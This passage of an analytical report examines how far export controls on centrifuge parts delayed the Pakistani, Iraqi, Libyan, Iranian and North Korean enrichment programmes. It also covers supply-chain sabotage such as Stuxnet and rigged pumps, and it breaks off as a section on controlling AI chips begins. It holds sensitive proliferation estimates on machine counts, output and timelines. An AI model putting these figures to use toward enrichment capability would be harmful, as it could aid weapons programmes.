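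The 60 per cent uranium means that even a small number of missing centrifuges matters, so a count that was precise enough in 2016 might not be now. By the standard formula, turning this material into weapons-grade uranium takes only about 2 to 3 units of separative work per kilogram, roughly a hundredth of the work needed from natural uranium. The 50 machines in the example would be nearly harmless if their owner had only natural uranium, but with this material they could in theory make about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a year, enough for one bomb by Albright's measure.

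In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images taken since the strikes showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images do not show what the vehicles carried. The agency also asked about the Isfahan enrichment plant, whose location Iran has not declared. It offered to examine the plant's design at an office in Tehran if Iran would not receive inspectors at the site, but no such examination had taken place by June.

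In its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about that plant, according to Reuters. Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the agency's reports one-sided and said cooperation would not improve while the present situation lasted (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

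## How long component controls delay a determined state

By the time British ministers restricted inverter exports in 1978, their officials had accepted that they might only be able to delay Pakistan. Supplier governments can seldom stop a determined state for good by refusing to sell it parts, so the value of refusing depends largely on how many months or years it delays the state.

### When a missing part costs time

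A refusal delays a programme only if the engineers would otherwise have been ready to use the part. Suppose they need two things before they can start a cascade: frequency converters, which they plan to import, and rotors, which they have to learn to make. They work on both at once. The converters would take 12 months to arrive and the rotors 30 months to get right, so the converters would sit in their crates for 18 months. Those 18 months are slack. If an export control adds d months to the search for converters, then

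delay = max(0, d − slack)

| What the controls add | Converters ready | Rotors ready | Cascade can start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| 15 months to the converters | Month 27 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| 24 months to the converters | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| 24 months to the converters and 6 to the rotors | Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 36 | 6 months |

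In the second row, officials could correctly report that they held up an order for 15 months, yet the cascade would start on time. In the last row, two controls that would each delay the cascade by six months on their own delay it by only six months together. Adding up the time lost on each refused order will therefore overstate the delay to the cascade.

Iraq and Libya both acquired parts or materials before they had the skills to use them. Iraq had tonnes of maraging steel that it could not form into good rotors, so refusing to sell it more would have changed little. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and did not successfully test one until October 2000. A buyer can also deliberately order parts or materials before it needs them, as Iraq did when it expected controls to tighten.

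The example can also understate the delay, because it assumes that problems with the converters don't slow work on the rotors. In a small programme, managers may have to move their best engineers off the rotors to copy a converter that nobody will sell them, which delays both tasks.

### The forecasts of 1960 and 1964

In 1960, Union Carbide analysts estimated that a country using small secret plants would need five to eight years to produce its first weapon, depending on its level of industry. They assumed that a non-industrial country would have help from a more advanced partner.

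The company returned to the subject four years later in *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), which drew on three more years of American centrifuge research. The table gives both sets of estimates, as the National Security Archive reports them.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
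| Limited industry | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | 8 years | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The last column is close to the 1960 estimates. Most of the increase came from allowing for countries that would have to work out the design themselves. The analysts thought this would delay an industrial country by three years and a middling one by two.

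Those are estimates of how much time secrecy added. The analysts also called export controls on advanced machines and critical components "highly desirable", but they did not estimate how much time refusing to sell hardware would add.

A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make every centrifuge component and ran a small cascade within 15 months. That was much faster than the company's forecasts might suggest, but the forecasts covered much more work, including a full plant, the chemical processing at either end and the weapon itself. The analysts also started from American requirements and multiplied them by a factor for each country's industrial capability, so the forecasts depend heavily on how well that factor reflects the ability to run an engineering project.

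They expected one of the available designs to cost $43.5 million to build at the 50-kilogram scale and $4.5 million a year to run, a heavy burden for a poor country. They included Gernot Zippe's original machine, a simple copy of a Soviet design, only for comparison, and did not consider it feasible even for a plant of that size. Fifty years later, Kemp used simple machines of this type as the basis for his argument against relying on export controls.

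### Three hundred protests and a two-year claim

In August 1981, Richard Williamson of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the campaign against Pakistan's purchases, and the agency concluded that tighter controls had caused a "two-year delay" in uranium enrichment. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, the United States had by then sent about 300 demarches, or formal diplomatic messages, asking other governments to stop particular sales. Britain had also sent an unknown number.

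The campaign depended on unusually close cooperation between the intelligence agencies that tracked the orders and the officials who wrote the protests. They wanted to exploit Pakistan's shortage of scientists, managers and especially engineers. If Pakistan could not buy parts made to its own specifications from advanced countries, it would have to make them itself, which would take longer.

Williamson credited Switzerland with stopping a supply of centrifuge rotors and France with stopping a supply of bellows, though 1,000 bellows had already gone through. A rotor made of four tubes needs three bellows, so 1,000 would equip about 330 such machines. At the output Glaser's figures imply for Pakistan's early design, those machines could make at most 3 or 4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Pakistan therefore had enough bellows to learn how to run cascades but not enough for a useful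 weapons plant. If the French refusal delayed Pakistan, it probably did so when Pakistan tried to expand.

The two-year figure is plausible but weakly supported. It came from an agency that had helped write the protests and had reason to think well of them. A list of blocked goods also does not show which part Pakistan was waiting for, and in August 1981 nobody knew when the plant would produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

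The CIA had been doubtful from the start, warning in December 1978, only a month after the first protests, that Pakistan might obtain the components it lacked. Its warning is consistent with Williamson's judgment, which concerned the length of the delay rather than whether Pakistan would succeed. Pakistan did succeed, though the protests may well have delayed it.

Pakistan's choice of design, rather than component controls, may explain some of the time it lost. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that the drawings Khan brought from the Netherlands were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up plans for a simpler centrifuge with a single rotor section to pursue it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of about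 two for countries that developed simple machines themselves.

On those figures, Khan's design delayed Pakistan by about four years, twice the delay that Williamson's agency attributed to the protests. The comparison may be unfair, since many of the countries in the average had more industry than Pakistan, which might have been slow even with a simple machine. The two explanations also overlap, because the difficult design needed bellows and very precise parts that Pakistan could not readily make, which gave foreign governments more exports to refuse.

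### Five programmes compared

Most of the dates below come from Montgomery's essay, the inspection record and Kemp's chapter about his research in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski. The dates do not all mark quite the same event. For example, Pakistan's date for a working machine is roughly when it had a design fit for production, and it would have tested prototypes earlier.

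| Country | Centrifuge work begins | First working machine | First sizeable cascade | First HEU from centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | About 1975 | About 1981 | By about 1983 | By about 1983 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 1990 | None | None |
| Libya | Early 1980s | October 2000 | None finished | None |
| Iran | About 1985 | Between 1999 and 2002 | 2006 | 60 per cent uranium in 2021 |
| North Korea | 1990s | Not publicly known | By 2010 | Not publicly known |

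Pakistan needed about eight years to build a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb every two years. In 1964, Union Carbide estimated that a country with limited industry would need seven years with inside knowledge and nine without. The two-year gap between these estimates is as long as the delay Williamson claimed, so they cannot be used to test his figure.

Iran took about 21 years to reach its first sizeable cascade, and Libya tried for about as long but never finished one. Suppliers had tightened their rules considerably after Pakistan built its plant, so the pattern is consistent with controls delaying these programs, but the countries also differed in many other ways.

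| Country | Bought abroad | Made at home | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Inverters, bellows and other parts | Little at first | A difficult design; rivalry between the uranium and plutonium programmes |
| Iraq | Drawings, rotors, materials and machine tools | Many parts for its early design, with a high reject rate | Too few skilled technicians; war and embargo |
| Libya | Complete centrifuges, parts and a workshop | Almost nothing | Poor management; doubtful commitment; embargo |
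| Iran | Drawings, parts and materials | Centrifuges in large numbers by 2009 | A poor first design; suspensions agreed in negotiations; sabotage |
| North Korea | Designs and aluminium tubes | Parts for a P-2 type machine, probably by 2009 | Not publicly known |

Libya offers the weakest evidence that the control lists cause delay. It failed to build a centrifuge in the 1980s, before the NSG controlled any dual-use goods, and later struggled even with complete machines. Montgomery adds that its leaders may have wanted the programme partly so they could bargain it away, which would have given them less reason to hurry.

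Iraq built a working centrifuge faster than any other country in the table with a known date. It had money and, more unusually, experienced German engineers who worked directly with its staff. Kemp thinks that only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help that was technically sound and came early enough for them to gain a useful capability sooner. Khan's customers got incomplete information about the same troublesome machine that had slowed Pakistan. Expert advice therefore seems to have saved more time than parts did, and controls on parts do little to stop such advice.

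Diplomacy caused part of Iran's delay, so it would be a serious mistake to attribute all 36 years to component controls. Iran suspended its enrichment work for much of the period between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments, and from 2016 it accepted limits under the nuclear deal. It enriched uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, after that deal had broken down. Iran could have done so earlier, so the date reflects a political decision as much as technical ability.

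### North Korea

North Korea was poorer and more isolated than the other four countries, yet it learned to make a fairly advanced centrifuge. Khan supplied it with enrichment technology in the 1990s. Montgomery writes that North Korea chose better than Iran or Libya by concentrating on the steel P-2 instead of the aluminium P-1, and that it moved quickly to making the parts at home.

North Korea's dealings abroad gave some warning of its centrifuge programme. North Koreans visited Pakistan, and North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suited a P-2 type centrifuge. Montgomery thinks governments could have used this intelligence to constrain the programme if they had handled it better. Kemp, however, writes that the visits and purchases raised suspicion but could not prove that North Korea was doing more than satisfying its curiosity.

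North Korea later gave American officials samples of its aluminium tubes, and the officials found traces of HEU on them. The traces suggested that the tubes had been near enrichment equipment, but did not establish that North Korea had made the HEU, which could have come from second-hand Pakistani equipment. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

Analysts have since identified another probable plant, at Kangson, and according to Montgomery its heat helped them find it. That is hard to reconcile with Wood and colleagues' calculation that a centrifuge plant emits about as much heat as a building where people prepare food. A weak heat signal may still be useful when analysts have other reasons to look at a particular building.

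North Korea's enrichment programme probably did not hasten its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium, but it has since allowed the country to build a larger arsenal. Export controls therefore failed to deny North Korea a capable centrifuge. Outsiders do not know when it first tried to run one, which parts it had to wait for, or how much material it still imports, so they cannot say whether the controls delayed it by ten years or not at all.

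### Kemp's twenty programmes

Kemp looked at 20 countries that had pursued centrifuges, including several that never built a bomb, such as Sweden, Italy and Australia. This kept him from relying only on the notorious cases, most of which involved smuggling. Seventeen of the 20 began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen developed such machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons material.

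Summaries of the study differ on the numbers. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* gives 14 of 21 programmes. Kemp's own chapter also gives 14, and *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, also gives a total of 21. The differences are too small to affect his argument.

Kemp found that programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams took about 15 months with basic metalworking equipment and no more than 15 technical staff. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

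He then estimates what a weapons plant would need. About 5,000 simple machines could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb of the more efficient type. A workshop with perhaps 15 to 30 workers, producing 20 machines a day, would make them in about a year. A German company offered a comparable centrifuge in 1959 for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money, so the machines might cost less than $10 million. The building, piping and control systems could cost more than that.

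These figures imply a total of about four years: two to develop the machine, one to build the plant's centrifuges and one to make the first bomb's worth of uranium. That is less than any of Union Carbide's estimates, but unlike them it excludes the work of building a weapon. It also excludes delays between the stages.

Kemp identifies the rotor material and the frequency converter as the most tightly controlled items in a basic centrifuge, and thinks most states could make or replace both. The first British centrifuges, for instance, ran on ordinary commercial electronics. He also writes that rotor material is controlled only once someone has formed it into rotor shapes. That is broadly true of aluminium, which the dual-use list covers only as tubes and cylinders, but the list covers maraging steel in almost any shape. His argument is therefore much stronger for a slow aluminium centrifuge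 than for a steel one.

Kemp's evidence for independence also needs care. The British team is one of his main examples of how little a programme needs, but by his own account the United States gave Britain centrifuge technology in 1960. The Soviet Union had used captured German and Austrian scientists. Kemp can answer that the American government had published the essentials of the Soviet design by 1960, so any later programme could start with much the same knowledge. But in that case "without foreign assistance" means only that a country had no direct help, not that it invented the centrifuge itself.

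He also counts Iraq and Libya among the 20 countries that "successfully acquired" centrifuges, though neither completed a cascade. Many of the others, such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, were already highly industrialised. The difficult step in his argument is inferring from their record that many or most developing countries could do the same today. In support, he cites better machine tools, desktop computers and a much larger open literature. He also argues that China, India, Brazil, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa all had programmes before they received foreign help, and that those programmes had either already succeeded or almost certainly would have without it, though for Pakistan and Iran this is a counterfactual judgement.

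*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation published by the US Department of Energy's research archive, takes the opposite view, that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to foreign suppliers because they could not make centrifuges on their own. But a government may buy parts because it cannot make them, because buying looks quicker, or because it distrusts its own engineers. Montgomery writes that the countries sought shortcuts because they lacked confidence in their own production and were attracted by the promise of quick results.

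### What controls may still achieve

Kemp accepts that export controls hold back high-performance centrifuges, and he does not propose abolishing the controls. The simple machines he describes each do roughly one unit of separative work a year, while Urenco's fourth generation does about 40, so a plant using simple machines must be much larger for the same output. A state limited to simple machines can still build its first bomb, but it needs thousands of them and has to keep them running. Denying it better centrifuges may slow the growth of its arsenal by years without delaying its first weapon.

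Controls also do more harm to badly run programmes than to well-run ones. Kemp told MIT News that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have limited Libya's programme, and possibly Iraq's, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, explains that if a state cannot import a finished part, it has to develop the part at home and spend time finding out why it fails. A competent team may lose a few months this way, but a team whose managers hide failures or change the plan every year may never find the fault.

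This makes Kemp's average less useful in practice. How quickly Sweden could build a centrifuge was irrelevant to a supplier deciding in 1998 whether to refuse an order from Libya. At least three of the five countries compared were slow to develop their own manufacturing, and Montgomery thinks export controls and poor organisation together held them back. He even calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, because the machines were hard to build and the orders for parts exposed the buyers.

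That conclusion assumes that states will keep taking the same shortcut. Kemp warns that if governments close the smuggling networks, the next state may stick with a simple centrifuge of its own instead of Khan's difficult design. It would also avoid the suppliers through whom intelligence agencies discovered Khan's customers. Tighter controls could therefore lead to a program that is faster and harder to detect than Libya's was.

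Another argument for controls is that they may have discouraged some governments from starting a programme. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, attributes the low number mainly to governments that weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. He thinks export controls contributed by making a weapons programme more expensive, slower and riskier. Kemp's 20 programmes would not include a government that dropped the idea because parts were hard to buy.

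Such cases could make controls look less effective than they are, but their importance is easy to overstate. Robichaud also credits security guarantees, the threat of sanctions and a widespread norm against acquiring nuclear weapons for states' restraint. Several countries in Kemp's study, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, mastered the centrifuge but did not build a bomb. A lack of parts cannot explain their restraint, and it may not explain much of the restraint of countries without centrifuges.

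### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most helpful evidence would be dated records from inside a programme showing when engineers were ready to use each important part, when they ordered it and when it arrived. Iraq comes closest to providing this because inspectors obtained documents and interviewed many of the people involved. Its records support a mixed account in which poor workmanship delayed the steel rotors and the embargo delayed the machine and fibre for making carbon ones. The war ended the programme before it was clear which problem would have lasted longer.

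Cabinet papers could show how much controls influenced states that decided not to start an enrichment program. Controls deserve more credit than Kemp gives them if ministers repeatedly raised the difficulty of importing equipment, and less if they mostly discussed alliances and cost.

The most direct test of Kemp's view would be a country of modest means that tried to build simple centrifuges at home after the dual-use list took effect in 1992. If it succeeded in about two years, the list would have caused little delay, but if a well-staffed and properly managed program took six years or more, the list would be a likely reason. Kemp's development times cannot provide this test because they come mainly from the 1960s and 1970s.

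A successful programme of that kind might also remain unknown. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned that the country had such plants about 34 years later, when Russia disclosed them.

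## Sabotage of centrifuge supply chains

Supplying a centrifuge part with a hidden fault can delay a buyer longer than refusing the order. After a refusal, the buyer at least knows that the part is missing, but engineers who install a faulty part have to work out why their machines fail. Sabotaged equipment reached Iran and Libya, and export controls helped create the opportunity.

### Why a secret buyer is easy to deceive

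A company that buys a frequency converter openly can visit the factory, test the product with the maker's engineers and return it if it fails. A secret enrichment programme gives up most of these protections. It cannot tell the manufacturer what the converter is for, and it often has to buy through dealers who prefer not to answer questions and whom it cannot take to court if they cheat it.

Mohammad Javad Zarif, the former foreign minister who helped negotiate Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, made a similar argument in January 2025. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* quotes him as saying that sanctions force Iran to buy "through multiple dealers instead of buying from a factory directly". He said that an enemy who infiltrates one dealer can install anything.

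A small number of bad parts can cause a lot of work. Suppose a plant needs 50 converters and one in every 100 on the black market has a hidden fault. The chance that the plant receives at least one bad converter is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The owner does not know which converter, if any, is bad, and so has to test all 50. More often than not, none is bad, but the testing still takes time.

Sabotage also conflicts with denial, because somebody has to let the sabotaged part through. If the fault fails to cause damage, or the buyer's engineers repair the fault, the programme gains a part that a refusal would have kept from it.

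### The Tinners and the vacuum pumps

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum equipment, began working with Khan in the mid-1970s. His sons Urs and Marco later joined him in supplying Libya's centrifuge programme, and all three also worked for the CIA. The agency paid the family as much as $10 million over four years, according to *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals*, an August 2008 *New York Times* investigation by Broad and Sanger that relied mostly on unnamed officials. Gary Samore, who ran non-proliferation policy at the National Security Council when the operation began, said it gave the United States its first indications that Iran had acquired centrifuges. A former official said the Tinners were also a source for the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts in October 2003.

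The Tinner family's work for the CIA is well established. In September 2012 the three men pleaded guilty in a Swiss court to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Albright and Rietz, who attended the hearing, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich told the judges about a $1 million contract, signed in June 2003 with a CIA front company.

Accounts differ on when the work began. American officials told Broad and Sanger that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000. Friedrich said in court that he made the first contact himself, and his answers suggested this was in 2003. Swiss prosecutors also date Urs's formal relationship with the agency to 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, though he may have been a reluctant source before that.

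The date affects how much of the sabotage can be attributed to the family. In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors found identical vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya that looked sound but did not work properly. Broad and Sanger report that investigators traced the pumps from the German manufacturer Pfeiffer Vacuum to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, where experts had made sure they would fail.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* adds that, according to the German magazine *Focus*, American national laboratories had bought seven such pumps in 2000. One reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. If the Tinners began working for the CIA only in 2003, they are less likely to have passed on pumps the laboratories had bought three years earlier. The Institute does not know whether they were involved. It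 thinks accounts of the family's role are often exaggerated, partly because the Tinners encouraged the exaggeration while facing prosecution.

Dawn reported that Urs Tinner claimed in a Swiss documentary to have sabotaged enrichment equipment so that it would fail on first use. He did not say which country the equipment was for. Business papers from March 2002 show him insisting on quality control for centrifuge parts, so he was probably not sabotaging them then. Swiss judges concluded that the Tinner family had helped the CIA mainly for money and from fear of the consequences of refusing, and had not shown that its help contributed significantly to ending the network.

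There is strong evidence that the CIA recruited the Tinner family, fairly good evidence that somebody tampered with the pumps, and weak evidence that the Tinners delivered them. Seven pumps probably did little damage by themselves.

### Fifty centrifuges in one night

In January 2007 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said he had learnt one night that all 50 centrifuges in a newly installed group had exploded. According to Fox News' *Iran announces installation of centrifuges to boost uranium enrichment*, he said President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad then called and told him, "Build these machines even if they explode 10 times more".

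Broad and Sanger date the failure to early 2006 and attribute it to a power supply shipped from Turkey, where the Khan network did business with two makers of industrial control equipment. Aghazadeh told a reporter in 2007 that Iranian investigators had found someone had manipulated the power supply. Afterwards, he said, "we checked all the imported instruments".

The loss is credible, because Aghazadeh had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. His explanation is less certain, since Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage and an official might prefer to blame a foreign saboteur. Still, a bad power supply would explain why 50 machines failed on the same night, because one converter can drive many centrifuges.

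In the *Jerusalem Post*, Evyatar (2010) gave a different cause for an explosion at Natanz in April 2006, saying that foreign saboteurs had fastened tiny explosive devices to the centrifuges. This account is hard to accept as it stands because Evyatar describes thousands of centrifuges already running, but Iran was still installing its first 3,000 in January 2007.

The damage does not seem to have delayed Iran much. The plant at Natanz used cascades of 164 machines, so the 50 damaged machines were less than a third of one cascade, and Iran operated its first sizeable cascade in the same year. Iran missed its target of installing 3,000 centrifuges by the end of 2006, but the explosion was only one of several possible reasons.

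### Explosives in a centrifuge platform

As an example of this danger, Zarif said in his 2025 interview that Iran's atomic energy organisation had bought a platform for centrifuges and that the Israelis had put explosives inside it. He did not say when this happened, who sold the platform or what it damaged.

ABC News linked his remark to an attack in April 2021 that damaged an underground enrichment hall at Natanz. A few months after the attack, Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, all but acknowledged on Israeli television that his agents were responsible. The programme said the marble base that a saboteur supplied for the centrifuges contained a large quantity of explosives.

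Other accounts do not easily fit this. Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) translates Zarif as saying that the Iranians detected the explosives, so he may have been describing a failed operation. According to the Iran Times (2021), Iran said the April 2021 attack was carried out by an Iranian named Reza Karimi, who had brought a bomb to the site's power plant and fled the country before it exploded.

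Zarif's statement is reasonable evidence that Iran found explosives in something it had bought, because it reflects badly on his own government, but it is poor evidence of what the operation achieved. He also favoured negotiating an end to sanctions, which gave him a reason to emphasise the dangers of buying through dealers.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, exploited Iran's dependence on particular equipment. It checked for control systems connected to enough frequency converters from Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Iran. It then changed the speed of the motors those converters drove and hid the change from the operators. According to press reports, the United States and Israel developed it, though neither has officially confirmed this.

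*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) explains why Stuxnet's target was probably the IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge. Stuxnet's code gives 1,064 hertz as the normal motor frequency. In 2008, an official from a government that followed Iran's programme had given the Institute the same figure for the IR-1.

The worm's developers apparently also knew which controllers and converters the plant used. The IAEA did not, although its inspectors visited regularly. Iran had obtained Siemens controllers of the relevant type in 2002 or 2003, and the agency established that Iran had probably diverted them to its nuclear programme. Siemens then stopped selling them to Iran, so Iran would have had to smuggle in any more. Intelligence about such purchases may have helped the attackers, though this is only an inference.

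The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007 and interfered with valves instead of motors. The damage usually associated with the worm came later. Albright and colleagues estimated from IAEA reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed.

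Up to 10 per cent of IR-1s also break each year in normal use, so a plant of this size could lose about 870 a year without sabotage. Iran seems to have lost more than that within about three months. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have caused this, but that would not explain why they ran for so long before failing. In November 2010 Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but he did not name Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues consider the worm a reasonable but unproven explanation.

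Most of the visible damage was in one of the plant's three halls, which had 18 cascades:

| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Estimates of how much time Iran lost to Stuxnet depend on what is measured. The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran* says the worm set back enrichment by months. In a February 2011 update quoted by the Iran Times, the Institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

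The table helps to reconcile these judgements. Six cascades in the hall were enriching uranium in November 2009, and six still were at the end of January. The cascades that Iran disconnected in between were probably spinning empty, so most of the machines it lost in the attack were not yet enriching uranium. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over those three months.

Some of the harm could have begun earlier, because 12 cascades in the hall had been enriching in June 2009. The plant also needed more uranium gas for each kilogram of product after February 2010, a sign that the centrifuges were working less efficiently. Albright and colleagues could not say whether Stuxnet was responsible.

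Export controls may have made Stuxnet more damaging by making the 1,000 centrifuges it destroyed harder to replace. In 2011 the Institute thought Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. Iran had already deployed about 9,000, and roughly 2,000 more had broken, half of them in normal operation. On those figures, Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 of the 2,000 to 5,000 machines that Iran would otherwise have had in reserve. Any shortage was temporary. By June 2025 Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges, most of them newer types.

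### Attacks on the workshops

Saboteurs who cannot tamper with parts in transit may attack the sites that make or assemble them. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) reports that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. In June 2021 an attack hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, which Iran Watch lists as a maker of rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel for both.

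Iran responded to the Karaj attack by moving the work. In January 2022 it told the IAEA that it would make parts for advanced centrifuges at Isfahan. Six weeks after setting up there, it had also moved all the Karaj machines to Natanz, according to *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz* (2022), a Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner. The attack therefore disrupted production for some months but did not end Iran's ability to make parts.

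The open attacks of June 2025 did much more damage because they hit several parts of the supply chain within days. The IAEA reported that they destroyed two buildings at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge components and hit a building in Tehran where it made and tested advanced rotors. Another strike hit the centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. The Institute estimated that the bombing destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge at Iran's three enrichment sites and severely damaged its ability to make more, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The estimate does not cover centrifuges in storage.

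There is little published evidence of rebuilding. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (November 2025) found clean-up and fortification at several places but little significant activity at the main ones. The institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Iran had put a new roof on a building at Isfahan. The neighbouring building was still in ruins, though somebody had cleared a way into it. The new roof could be there to shelter repairs or to hide salvage work from satellites.

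Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Granados and Breeden (2026) that he had seen no intensive effort to recover equipment. According to an Institute analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post, the war that began later that month did little new damage to enrichment sites because the attackers concentrated on places connected with making a weapon.

On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. His statement, quoted in WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers only those facilities. Iran could set up a few machine tools in an ordinary industrial building elsewhere, and inspectors without access to the country's workshops would have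 little chance of noticing.

### The side effects

Sabotage gives a government another reason to make parts at home. Aghazadeh's staff could inspect imported equipment, but a converter from a trusted Iranian factory would need less checking. Sanctions and export controls also pushed Iran to make its own parts, so nobody can say how much of its domestic production is due to sabotage. When a country makes more of its own parts, outsiders have fewer foreign orders to notice.

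Fear of sabotage also makes a programme more secretive. After the Karaj attack, Iran built an anti-drone cage around one of its buildings at Isfahan. Secrecy can also slow a programme. Rodgers thought that Iran's crackdown on suspected spies after June 2025 had disrupted nuclear work, presumably because some of the suspects were needed for it.

Inspectors also lost access. The Karaj attack destroyed one IAEA camera and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. After a standoff of several months, it let the agency install replacements in December 2021. In June 2025 the attackers bombed workshops that the agency had once monitored. No public evidence shows that they used information from inspectors, but Iran now has more reason to leave any new workshop off the lists it gives the IAEA. Reuters reported that the agency had also arranged to visit the newly declared Isfahan enrichment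 plant on 13 June 2025. The bombing began that day, and the visit never took place.

An attack can also provoke the enrichment it is meant to prevent. Unnamed intelligence officials thought Iran might need up to nine months to restore production after the April 2021 attack on Natanz, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Janes. President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would respond by installing better centrifuges and enriching uranium to 60 per cent, three times its previous level. Iran might have taken these steps anyway, because it wanted bargaining power in talks on the nuclear deal. But the 60 per cent uranium has made even a few surviving centrifuges a concern.

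Keeping a sabotage operation secret can obstruct the prosecution of smugglers. Under American pressure, the Swiss government destroyed about 900,000 computer files from the Tinner case, some of which could have helped show who else had received Khan's designs. Prosecutors recovered enough copies to secure the guilty pleas, but the sons served no time beyond what they had already spent in custody, and their father received a suspended sentence. The dispute also exposed details of the operation, and the Institute says this alerted Iran to sabotaged equipment.

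Sabotage also harms lawful manufacturers. Pfeiffer sold its pumps to American laboratories, and what later happened to the pumps gave its other customers a reason to wonder what might be inside a genuine product. Zarif complained about dealers, which implied that buying directly from the factory would be safer. If buyers stop believing that, they have less reason to use a lawful route such as the procurement channel in the 2015 deal, which at least let governments see the orders.

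## Which AI hardware inputs are controlled, and how they compare with centrifuge parts

Governments may one day be unable to find every site with enough computing power to train or run a dangerous AI system, just as they cannot be sure of finding every centrifuge plant. They could then control the chips, memory and machines that such sites depend on. Refusing orders could stop or delay a project, and the orders themselves could reveal it. The need is less pressing than it was with centrifuges, because the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts and are about as hard to hide as the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant was. The need would grow if AI became efficient enough for small sites to train or run a dangerous system.

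### From design software to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the large number of multiplications an AI model requires. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first sold for video games. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones but does not manufacture them.

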